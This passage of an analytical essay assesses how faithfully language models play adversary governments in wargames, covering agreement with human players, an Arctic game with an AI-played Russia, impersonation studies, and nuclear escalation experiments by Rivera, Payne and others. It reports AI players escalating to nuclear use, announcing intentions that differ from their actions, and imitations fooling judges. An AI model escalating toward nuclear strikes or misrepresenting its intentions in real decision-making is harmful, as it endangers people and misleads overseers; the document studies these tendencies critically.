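One possible reason for the drop in agreement is that the second round left out the wildfire, the exercise with the highest agreement. Its six organisations made 18 choices, which accounts for the difference between the 63 choices in the first round and the 45 in the second. Gemini matched 34 choices in the first round. If those included all 18 from the wildfire, it matched only 16 of the other 45, one more than in the second round. The missing exercise cannot explain the whole drop, though. Even if Mistral matched all 18 wildfire choices, its matches on the remaining exercises still fell from 12 of 45 to 7 of 45.

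The models also had less information than the students, who heard the results of the first round and discussed them before choosing again. In their printed prompt, Solopova and colleagues ask a model to give every actor's decisions for both rounds in a single answer. They tell it to act as an experienced intelligence analyst, so one analyst decides for all sides and never has to respond to anyone else's move. This is closer to Green and Armstrong's role thinking than to their more accurate role-playing.

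Early differences also affect later choices. If a model matches 54 percent of single choices, and the matches are independent, it will match all three of a government's choices only about 16 percent of the time. By the second round, most governments in the model's version of the crisis have a different history from those in the students' version, so a sensible player might have good reasons to choose differently.

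A fairer test of the second decision would give the model everything the students had done and learned so far and ask only for the next move. Letting the model continue from its own choices is also useful, but tests whether the game as a whole looks human. Lamparth's game avoided the problem by presenting every team with the same situation in the second move, whatever it had done in the first, so no team faced the consequences of its own decisions.

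The models did share one tendency with the students. Both chose more severe actions in the second round. This is weaker evidence that the models play like the students if the second-round menus offered harsher actions, because a player choosing at random would then have escalated too.

### Stand-ins for stand-ins

In the Taiwan game, the models played American officials, and the experts they were compared with leaned toward an American perspective. Some of those experts had worked in government, so they were reasonable substitutes for real officials. But nobody played China, so the game did not test an AI-played opponent.

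The students played America's rivals, including China and Russia, but they prepared with a short presentation and a country profile. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, argues that wargames in general produce data about their players, whose appetite for risk comes partly from their careers and culture. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange people are.

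A model's agreement with human players is weak evidence of its agreement with the target actor. Suppose a model matches role-players on 54 percent of decisions, and the role-players match the real party on 62 percent, as Green's did. The model's agreement with the real party could then be anywhere from 16 percent, if it repeats all the players' mistakes, to 92 percent, if it matches the players only when they are right and makes the real party's choice whenever they are wrong.

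Agreement between a language model and American players may overstate how well the model plays China. Both may have learned about China from many of the same English-language books and articles. If so, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and each shared mistake would raise the agreement score. One way to check would be to run the game with two groups playing China, one American and one Chinese. Chinese academics or retired officials are not China's leaders either, but if the model's choices were closer to the Americans' than to theirs, that would be a sign that it had learned an outsider's picture of China.

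## Can specialists recognise the real adversary in the AI's play?

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which a language model played Russia. Its opponents were 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries, who deal with the real Russia in their work and represented their own governments in the game. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by the Northern Fleet, anchored in Norway's exclusive economic zone near the Arctic islands of Svalbard. Wolfe, who heads the institute's wargaming programme, published an account of the game in June 2026. The model was an off-the-shelf "ChatGPT 4.0", already a generation old at the time, and Wolfe reports no games with a newer one.

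### How the model decided for Russia

The persona prompt told the model to decide as a coordinated state apparatus under Vladimir Putin and his Security Council. It gave each institution a weight, with the largest for Putin's regime. The other institutions included the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and two intelligence services. Risky actions carried an escalation penalty based on the average risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force, and the foreign ministry's rose by 0.1 if diplomatic backlash grew.

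Raising an actor's weight by 0.1 can leave the decision unchanged, as an invented example shows. Suppose the regime has a weight of 0.5 and the defence ministry 0.3. On a ten-point scale, the regime rates blocking a Norwegian ship 8 and seizing its crew 4, while the ministry rates them 4 and 8. Blocking scores 5.2 (0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4) and seizing scores 4.4. After NATO uses force, the ministry's weight rises to 0.4 and the scores become 5.6 and 5.2, so Russia still blocks the ship, even before the escalation penalty is applied. Wolfe found that the real adjustments made no meaningful difference to the pattern of play. A language model can also write a decision without calculating these scores, so the weights may have mattered even less than the arithmetic suggests.

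In each of the game's five turns, the attachés had 30 minutes to agree on a NATO response by majority, and the model produced a single Russian decision, which could combine several actions. A gamemaster checked this decision for obvious errors but did not rewrite it.

When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged media footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and ordered underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some of the attachés then wanted to keep pressing, while others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument.

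### What the specialists recognised

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia assessed the AI's play afterwards and found its ambiguous, deniable pressure realistic. The AI combined legal claims, economic measures, propaganda and military moves while staying below the level that would unite NATO against it, as Russia has done in real disputes.

The specialists also thought the AI was too calm. It never made a nuclear threat, sent a personal message from one head of state to another or took any disproportionate action. One specialist compared Russia's approach to escalation to a repeated game of chicken, which was largely missing from the AI's play. The AI's aim was often unclear, as when it proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no obvious Russian purpose. Its plans always worked smoothly, without the corruption, supply problems and poor communication that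 hamper real Russian operations.

Much of what the specialists praised and criticised may have come from the prompt. Wolfe says the weighting steered the model toward pressure short of open conflict, and that the escalation penalty "inherently rewarded caution". The prompt also described Russia's institutions but not how Putin takes risks, and it left out military intelligence, which runs many of Russia's deniable operations. To the extent that the prompt shaped the play, the specialists were grading the institute's description of Russia. Specific tactics such as the staged footage probably came more from the model. Wolfe also suspects that language models default to reasoned, consensus-style answers, but one game cannot separate that tendency from the effect of the penalty.

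One game is also not enough to judge volatility. If the real Russia made a nuclear threat in one out of three such crises, a perfect copy would make none in two out of three games.

The assessments also show how hard it is to decide what counts as a mistake. The AI invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, and Wolfe counts this as a success because it forced the attachés to debate how to answer a baseless claim. But Wolfe lists the AI's "Scientific Safety Zone" as an error. The AI justified the zone with a 1974 maritime safety convention, and the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. A real government might make a false legal claim on purpose. An offer of better terms for Russian gas shipments to Poland is easier to call a mistake, because Poland buys no liquefied gas from Russia.

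For a planner, the most serious complaint is that the AI sometimes seemed to apply pressure whatever NATO did, like the opponent in the survey-ship example that ignored the naval escort. But Wolfe also says that the AI moved its pressure from one domain to another in response to NATO, so it is unclear whether the complaint is right. Replaying the same turn with a different NATO move would test this directly.

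### The comparison the game lacked

No human team played Russia, and nobody rated the moves without knowing who had made them. The appendices list the participating countries, the four outside reviewers and the order of play, but Wolfe gives no scores and no measure of how much the reviewers agreed. The reviewers agreed in some areas and raised "widely different concerns" in others.

Without a human red team for comparison, the exercise cannot show whether the faults belong to the AI or to wargames in general. A human team with a few minutes per turn might also have left out supply problems and nuclear threats. Wolfe says the AI did well at forcing the kind of difficult choices that a human red team would produce, but this cannot be checked without such a team either. The reviewers also knew they were assessing a machine. One called its play logical and measured, which is what many people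 expect of a computer, and might have described the same moves differently if they had come from a retired diplomat.

Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leader to the prompt, with triggers such as humiliation that would make the AI take more risks. That may well produce a more convincing portrayal of Russia. But if specialists supply the profile and then approve the result, they have only confirmed that the model followed their description.

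### The estimate of September 1962

Specialists can also be wrong about the real actor. In an estimate issued on 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base strategic missiles in Cuba, because this would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites there.

Sherman Kent headed the CIA office responsible for the estimate. In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), he explains that the analysts had no direct evidence of the missiles, so they reasoned from Moscow's caution in earlier crises. They also assumed that Moscow knew how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. Kent wrote that they missed the decision to send missiles because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". If an AI-played Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba in a wargame that September,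 the same analysts would probably have called him unrealistic and accepted a more cautious version.

The analysts even had the motive roughly right. They thought the build-up was mainly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007) cites later historical work by John Lewis Gaddis suggesting that Khrushchev's main concern was losing Cuba to an invasion. An AI-played leader could likewise have the right motives and still choose the wrong action.

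Kent defended his analysts by pointing out that hundreds of their other estimates had been correct. This is fair, since one famous failure is little evidence of how often specialists are wrong. But he also thought that specialists can predict a leader who is well informed, consults advisers and follows his country's traditional policy, and will usually miss a sudden departure from that policy. Planners run wargames partly to prepare for such departures. In Green and Armstrong's experiments, where the outcomes were less familiar, specialists forecasting alone did hardly better than students.

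Smith criticises the analysts for imagining the Soviet decision-maker as "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". The reviewers of the Arctic game made much the same complaint about the AI. The reviewers may be right, but specialists who have learned to expect volatility can also overestimate it. Smith also describes a "paradox of expertise", in which experts struggle to recognise a radical change in their own field. John McCone, the CIA director, did expect the missiles and said so in August, but a panel that reported only its majority view would have left his out.

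Human red teams are no more reliable as a standard. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up a mock Kremlin staff, including some former Communists. The staff soon gave "impeccable Marxist solutions" to Soviet problems, which Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have considered for a moment. They knew the ideology well but not how the people in power would use it. A persona prompt built from official doctrine could fail in the same way.

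### When the AI and its judges share a stereotype

Like American wargame players, specialists can share a model's mistakes, because they have read and often written the texts it learned from. If those texts exaggerate a government's caution, the model will play that government too cautiously and the specialists will find its play realistic.

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) tested whether experts could tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of GPT-3, now a very old model, after it was trained on his writings. The researchers put ten questions to both Dennett and the model, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to find his answer among the five. They succeeded 51 percent of the time, while guessing would have given 20 percent and the researchers had expected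 80 percent.

One question asked whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs. Eleven of the experts chose an answer from the model saying that some robots already had them, and only 5 chose Dennett's own answer, which denied that existing machines have beliefs. Schwitzgebel (2025), one of the researchers, argues in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the experts knew Dennett's work well. For most of his career, Dennett had held that even a chess computer can count as having beliefs, and he became more sceptical about AI only near the end. The older view dominated both the model's training text and the experts' idea of him.

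Specialists who judge by their picture of a leader can find an AI-played version more authentic than the real one. Suppose a leader acts in character in four crises out of five and surprises everyone in the fifth. The specialists would approve every decision by an AI that always acts in character, but only 80 percent of the leader's own. Consulting more specialists wouldn't help if they had all learned the same picture.

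### Telling imitations from originals

People who do not know the target well often prefer the imitation. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo answered questions from the BBC debate programme *Question Time* as the real panellists, given only the opening paragraph of each person's Wikipedia page. A representative sample of 948 Britons judged the imitations more authentic than the panellists' actual answers, although the difference was small when they saw both side by side. The raters gave lower marks to real answers credited to the wrong person, so they did use some knowledge of the speakers. But they judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answers, and this barely affected how authentic they found an imitation. The real answers were transcripts of live speech, so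 the model's tidier prose may have given it an unfair advantage.

Similarly, people who rated conversations with companion chatbots for *CompanionSim* (2026) found the chatbots more natural in simulated conversations than in real logs.

Judges who know the target personally can be harder to fool. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of a volunteer's private messages to imitate the volunteer with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile, often preferred the simulated replies to the real ones. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies most often. These panels are very small, but they suggest that a test using judges who don't know the target well measures only whether the AI sounds like a plausible person. Specialists on a foreign leader fall somewhere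 between the two groups, since they know the public record well but have seldom watched the leader make decisions in private.

Even friends can fail to spot an impostor who also knows the person being imitated. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a participant chatted by text with two friends, one of whom was pretending to be the other, and had to say which was genuine. Participants were right in 17 of 30 rounds (57 percent), which is consistent with guessing. Those who guessed wrong still rated their confidence at 72 percent on average.

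Wellyanto and colleagues then used Gemini 1.5 Pro, another old model, to imitate the lead author, drawing on a decade of his messages. His friends and colleagues chose the AI over a human impostor in 7 of 10 rounds and the real author over the AI in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance. A test would need about 85 independent judgements to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 65 percent from guessing. Four reviewers judging each turn of a five-turn wargame once could supply at most 20, and those would not be independent because each turn follows from the last.

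Judges may fail to spot an imitation because it is good or because they don't know how to recognise the real thing. Checking whether they agree with one another can help show which. *PersonaForge* (2026) asked annotators whether 64 transcripts came from real users of an AI system or from simulated ones. They called 75 percent of the real sessions human and 72 percent of those from the full simulator. Their overall accuracy was 52 percent, and they agreed with one another no more than expected by chance (a Fleiss' kappa of −0.04). The simulator may be excellent, but the annotators' failure to detect it is weak evidence of that, because they had no shared way of recognising a real user.

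In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) asked reviewers whether computer-controlled opponents in text games behaved realistically. The reviewers accepted 13 of 30 episodes with a fully scripted opponent and 29 of 30 after Claude Haiku 4.5 took over the unscripted moves. However, the reviewers' agreement, corrected for chance, was near zero, with kappas of 0.11 and −0.13. Kappa can be misleading when nearly every verdict is the same. If two reviewers each reject one episode in 30, but not the same one, they agree on 28 and get a kappa slightly below zero. Studies should therefore report the individual verdicts as well as kappa.

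### A blind test of an AI-played adversary

A better version of the Arctic test would give several specialists a series of crises, each with a set of possible next moves. One move would be what the real government did. The others would come from the AI playing that government, a human red team given the same briefing, and the same AI playing an unnamed state. An editor would put every move into the same plain format so that the specialists couldn't identify its source from fluent prose or a factual slip. Before any discussion, each specialist would estimate how likely the government was to make each move.

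The unnamed state is there to test whether the specialists can recognise this particular government at all. The wrongly credited answers in the study by Herbold and colleagues serve the same purpose. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar precaution in work by Park and colleagues, who had people rank the believability of AI agents against other versions of the agents and material produced by humans.

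The table gives three invented results, as the percentage of moves from each source that specialists consider likely for Russia.

| | Real moves | AI as Russia | Human red team | AI as unnamed state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | 80 | 78 | 60 | 35 | The specialists can recognise Russia, and the AI plays it well |
| Result 2 | 60 | 62 | 58 | 60 | The specialists cannot tell Russia from any other state |
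| Result 3 | 55 | 80 | 75 | 40 | The specialists and the AI share a stereotype of Russia |

Without the real moves and the unnamed state for comparison, the AI's scores of 78 in the first result and 80 in the third would look equally good. Even the first result would show only that the AI's moves are as believable as Russia's. An AI can make believable moves in the wrong crises, so its decisions also need to be compared with the real ones case by case.

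The panel should include specialists who disagree about the adversary, and none who helped write the prompt. Their individual ratings should be published so that readers can see when one specialist dissents, as McCone did.

Finding suitable real moves is the hardest part. Specialists will recognise any famous crisis. The model will too, which is also the main difficulty with back-tests. Little-known disputes and newly declassified decisions are safer. Removing names and dates helps disguise a case, but it also removes details that specialists use to judge what a government would do.

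## Does the behaviour come from the actor, the model or the game?

The AI-played Russia in the Arctic game never made a nuclear threat, and specialists thought it too calm. In other simulations, AI players have turned to nuclear weapons in almost every game. Either result could come from the description of the actor, from the language model or from the rules of the game. Only behaviour that comes from the description helps a planner predict a real government.

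The argument over nuclear escalation began with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 types of action. The study tested five models, all now very old. All five escalated early on, even when the game began without a conflict, and none reliably de-escalated later. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and such attacks made up about 0.2 percent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The rate was about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

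### Nuclear weapons in 20 games out of 21

Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which also have successors now. In each game, two models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One leader was a cautious young president with the larger nuclear arsenal, and the other was an unpredictable premier with the larger army. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's action until both had chosen.

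The models chose from 30 actions, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program then shifted territory toward the side that had chosen the more severe action, and a side with a large enough lead won outright.

Twenty of the 21 games (95 percent) reached what Payne counts as tactical nuclear use, and 16 (76 percent) reached the level of threats against cities. In the one game that did not reach tactical use, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

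| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The 95 percent probably overstates how often the models decided to use nuclear weapons. Payne appears to count every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, but two of those six actions are threats. A side that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons. The program also simulated accidents by randomly making some nuclear-level actions more severe, so a threat could turn into a strike. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way, and only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

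GPT-5.2 changed most when there was a deadline. It escalated to tactical nuclear use in one of its six appearances without a deadline, and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. One deadline briefing said that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered" to save the regime. But GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a race for mineral deposits whose briefing didn't mention them, which suggests that the deadline had some effect of its own.

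The models could choose from eight concessions, but none chose any of them in about 650 decisions. In *Shall we play a game?*, a summary for general readers, Payne (2026) calls this perhaps the most alarming result, but the game rewarded the more severe action with territory, so a model trying to win had little reason to concede.

### Three explanations

League and Dawson expected their AI players to escalate as Payne's had. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a border crisis and let the players set their own aims and write their own moves. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In a third version, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

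League and Dawson suggest from this that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. They concede that a few runs of each version cannot establish this. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players had free-form moves and, at first, no assigned goals. They don't know which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, blame the text that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, while much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, and they express their doubts in private. If Panda and Reddie are right, a model playing a government may behave the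 way the government wants its adversaries to expect.

Rivera and colleagues had already proposed a similar explanation as a hypothesis to test later. It fits the behaviour of GPT-4-Base, which had no further training after its initial training on text and was much more likely to use nuclear weapons than models that did. This is only indirect evidence, because GPT-4-Base also follows instructions less reliably. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text. Payne suspects that the further training restrains GPT-5.2 until a deadline makes restraint mean certain defeat. Panda and Reddie reverse his hypothesis, describing it as if that training caused the escalation.

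Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War framing steered the models. He replies that some historical grounding is desirable because it lets models draw on their training. He adds that each model played both countries and kept its own style in both roles, and that three models given the same briefings behaved very differently. He argues that if the framing had determined the results, the models would have converged on the careful crisis management of the Cold War.

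In one scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going past a first nuclear warning. This is good evidence that the model matters, so League and Dawson go too far if they mean that disposition plays no part. But differences between models cannot show what the game contributed, because all three played under the same rules. A rule that rewards severity could push every model toward escalation and still leave some more aggressive than others.

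### What should change and what should not

An experiment can separate the influences of the actor, the model and the game by changing one feature at a time. Irrelevant changes should have little effect on a faithful opponent's decisions, but giving it a different actor to play should change them if the real actors would decide differently.

Suppose a model plays a real government in a border dispute like League and Dawson's. The designer chooses one version as the baseline and makes each of these changes separately.

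| Feature | Change from the baseline | What a faithful opponent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Replace the government with a more cautious one | Become more cautious, by as much as the two governments differ |
| Model | Give the same prompt to another developer's model | Decide the same way |
| Goal | Add an instruction to settle the dispute on its terms | Change as the government would if it adopted that aim |
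| List of actions | Replace free text with a menu | Decide the same way, if the menu includes what the government would do |
| Wording | Rephrase the briefing or reorder the menu | Decide the same way |
| Language | Translate the briefing | Decide the same way |

Deciding the same way means choosing each action about as often over many runs. The right response to a new goal is the hardest to specify, because a government's aims are part of what the model should represent. The model has to invent these aims if the designer leaves them out, and if given only one, it may pursue it despite consequences that no real government would accept.

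Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination, such as a goal that causes escalation only when the available actions include nuclear weapons. Finding these effects requires testing features in combination, as *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) does for eight models and six roles in a simulated dispute over Greenland.

### Changing the actor and the model

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested how the actor's name affects what models recommend. They wrote 400 short scenarios, swapped the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions, and put these to seven models of GPT-4o's generation. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

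A follow-up, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It collected about 380,000 answers to questions based on 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, seven of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use most often when the acting state was North Korea.

The models react to the actor's name, but neither benchmark can show whether they react correctly, because neither has right answers. Both also test what the models think a state should do, rather than what they predict it will do. The North Korean result could be accurate, since nearly all the nuclear choices were threats, which North Korea often makes. It could also reflect the problem Panda and Reddie describe, in which models treat a government's public threats as a guide to its decisions.

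Payne's defence of his framing counts against the models as faithful opponents. His president had a moderate tolerance for risk and his premier a high one, so a model should have played them differently, but its style stayed much the same. Gemini did use the briefing's word "bravado" in its private reasoning as the premier, so the persona affected at least its vocabulary. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant difference between teams of pacifists and teams of sociopaths.

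The behaviour depends heavily on the model. In the nuclear benchmark, the share of nuclear choices in the escalation scenarios ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 27 differed significantly. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulations of a military crisis with three older models. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90, so at most one of them can be an accurate stand-in for the government they both played.

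### Changing the goal, the end point and the menu

League and Dawson's third version is the most direct evidence on goals, but it comes from a handful of runs. The evidence on deadlines is better. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a much simpler game in which two players choose each round between attacking and doing nothing. A player's best outcome is to attack a passive opponent, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and the worst is to be attacked while passive. The game ends after the first attack, or after ten rounds if nobody attacks.

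GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played every version of the game 20 times. When the players did not know how many rounds there would be, 65 percent of games ended in an attack. When Chupilkin told them there would be exactly ten rounds, every game did. Adding a third player raised the rate from the original 65 percent to 81 percent, while letting the two players exchange messages lowered it from 65 percent to 42.5 percent.

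The ten-round version changed only what the players knew about when the game would end, so it is better evidence that deadlines affect behaviour than Payne's own games are. But the players' reasoning often followed the textbook argument that if both sides will attack in the last round, there is no point in waiting. Applying that argument to an abstract game does not necessarily show how a head of government would respond to a deadline. Chupilkin does not claim that the results generalise to states.

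The effect of a menu is harder to isolate, and League and Dawson have proposed an experiment to do so. Some of it can be predicted from the options alone. Six of Payne's 30 actions count toward his 95 percent figure, so two players choosing at random would take at least one of them in 96 percent of seven-turn games (1 − 0.8¹⁴), and Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. His models were clearly not choosing at random, because they avoided every concession. But random choice would produce a figure at least as high, so the 95 percent alone does not show a preference for nuclear weapons.

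In the nuclear benchmark, two of the five escalation options are nuclear. A random player would choose one of them 40 percent of the time, so the models' rate of 8 to 23 percent is well below chance. They chose actual nuclear use, rather than a threat, in at most 1.9 percent of answers.

The number of decisions also matters. If each choice in Payne's game had an independent 5 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80 percent of average-length games would include at least one strike. A benchmark with one decision and a game with 30 can therefore give very different impressions of the same model.

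### Changing the wording and the language

Small changes to a prompt can make an AI player escalate much less. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, running each version ten times. Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, and asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions cut it by 28 percent. These requests added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

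Elbaum and Panter find this reassuring because it means users can control escalation. It is less reassuring for someone trying to imitate a particular government, who can make the opponent more or less aggressive without learning which level is right. A request to consider de-escalation might reasonably change a real leader's decision too. But lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the score by 38 percent, and that setting, which controls the randomness of a model's output, has no equivalent in a real leader.

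A model sometimes makes different decisions even when it is asked the same question. In the nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and shuffled the options each time. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The order of the options may explain some of the variation. The rest is not necessarily a fault, because a real government's choices also vary, but nobody knows whether they vary this much.

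Jensen and colleagues also added two sentences to some prompts. One described a threat to the state's survival, and the other mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. With these additions, three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often. A government should react to a threat to its survival, but not to a reminder of an option already on the list. Because the two sentences always appeared together, their effects cannot be separated.

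The language of the prompt can matter more than any of these changes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a fictional country in the last round of a board game. The country could destroy its opponent with nuclear weapons without facing retaliation. Touchent ran each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of the English runs and 17 percent of the Japanese ones. When its country was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. When it was losing badly, the language made little difference (97 against 90 percent). Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

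Touchent then told Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version where its country was winning. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. It had launched in 40 percent of runs with the same prompt before Touchent added the instruction, so telling it to do all its analysis in English more than doubled the rate.

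Touchent's country was fictional, so the language should have made no difference. For a real government, it is less clear whether language should matter. League and Dawson cite research by Waight and colleagues in *Nature*, which found that models give more regime-friendly answers in the languages of countries that tightly control their press. Prompting an AI-played Russia in Russian might bring it closer to how Russian officials think, or only to what Russian state media publish. Researchers could find out by comparing its decisions when prompted in Russian and in another language with those Russia has actually made.

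### How many runs are enough

These experiments mostly ran each version between a few and 30 times. If an opponent uses nuclear weapons in a share *p* of games, the chance of seeing no nuclear use in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate still compatible with seeing no nuclear use in *n* games.

| Games without nuclear use | Highest compatible rate |
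|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An opponent that uses nuclear weapons in most games could therefore still play three peaceful ones. By the same calculation, a researcher needs 59 games to have a 95 percent chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs in 5 percent of games.

Three games can still rule out an extreme rate. If League and Dawson's first version had the 95 percent rate that Payne reports, three games without nuclear use would happen about once in 8,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap between the two studies. League and Dawson's evidence about the goal is weaker. Suppose they ran three games without the goal and three with it, and only the three with it ended in nuclear use. If the goal made no difference, all three nuclear games would still be the ones with the goal one time in 20.

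Comparing two versions takes more runs than spotting a rare event. A researcher needs about 82 games of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 20 to 40 percent. League and Dawson want to compare menus with free text, and assigned goals with the players' own. That makes four combinations and about 330 games, which fits their estimate of a few hundred runs. Testing whether a goal has a stronger effect with a menu than with free text would take about twice as many games, if the two effects differ by 20 points.

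All those games would describe one model in one scenario. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues use the scenario rather than the answer as their unit of analysis, so their evidence on escalation comes from 76 scenarios, however many times the models answered each one. League and Dawson also recommend using a single version of the model throughout, because an update midway would change the player as well as the feature the researcher meant to test.

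## Can simulated leaders reproduce decisions taken in past crises?

A back-test puts an AI-played leader into a past crisis and compares its choice with what the real leader did. Unlike comparisons with students or specialists, it measures the AI against the actor it stands for. The main difficulty is that the model's training data usually includes how the crisis ended.

Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba can illustrate the steps of a fair test:

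1. The researchers choose all their cases before running any of them, by a rule that does not depend on how the crises ended. If they include only bold moves, a player that always makes bold moves will look accurate. Cuba needs to sit alongside occasions when Soviet leaders considered a risky step and decided against it.
2. They fix the date of the decision. Soviet leaders approved the plan in May 1962, so the briefing has to stop there.
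3. They supply only what the actor knew. Khrushchev knew about the American missiles in Turkey, but not that a spy plane would photograph his own in October.
4. They list the options open at the time, such as sending only conventional weapons or doing nothing.
5. They run the case many times and record how often the model chooses each option.
6. They score those frequencies against the record, and check whether a simple rule based on how such crises usually end would have done as well.

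### WarAgent and the outbreak of the world wars

*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (Hua, Fan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early back-test on the two world wars and China's Warring States period. A language model played each country using a profile of its leadership, armed forces, resources, history, main policies and public mood. The 1914 version had eight countries and began with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. In each round, every country chose from a menu that included waiting, mobilising, declaring war and proposing an alliance. Hua and colleagues disguised the countries' names and changed some minor facts so that the models would not simply repeat history. They ran each scenario seven times with GPT-4, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, all now very old.

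After six rounds, the researchers compared the simulated alliances, wars and mobilisations with lists of the real ones based on Wikipedia. They scored wars by dividing the number of pairs of countries at war on both lists by the number at war on either. They scored mobilisation the same way, and alliances by how similarly the two lists grouped the countries. For 1914, GPT-4 averaged 78 percent on alliances, 55 percent on wars and 92 percent on mobilisation. GPT-3.5 averaged 43, 8 and 78 percent.

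Some of these scores are easy to reach. On the historical list, seven of the eight countries had mobilised (all but the United States), so a program that always mobilised all eight would score 88 percent. A world war also broke out in every run with every model, including a GPT-3.5 run in which Britain fought France and Russia.

The list of wars that Hua and colleagues used for scoring is also wrong, because it omits Britain's declaration of war on Germany on 4 August 1914, the last day of the period they scored. Britain fought Germany in only one of GPT-4's seven runs. That run also included all five wars on the list, but it scores 83 percent (5 divided by 6) instead of 100 percent because the war between Britain and Germany counts as an error.

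The list doesn't record who declared war on whom, either. In the same run, Russia and France declared war on Germany, but in 1914 Germany declared war on both. The run gets full marks for these two wars, even though all three governments decided differently from the real ones.

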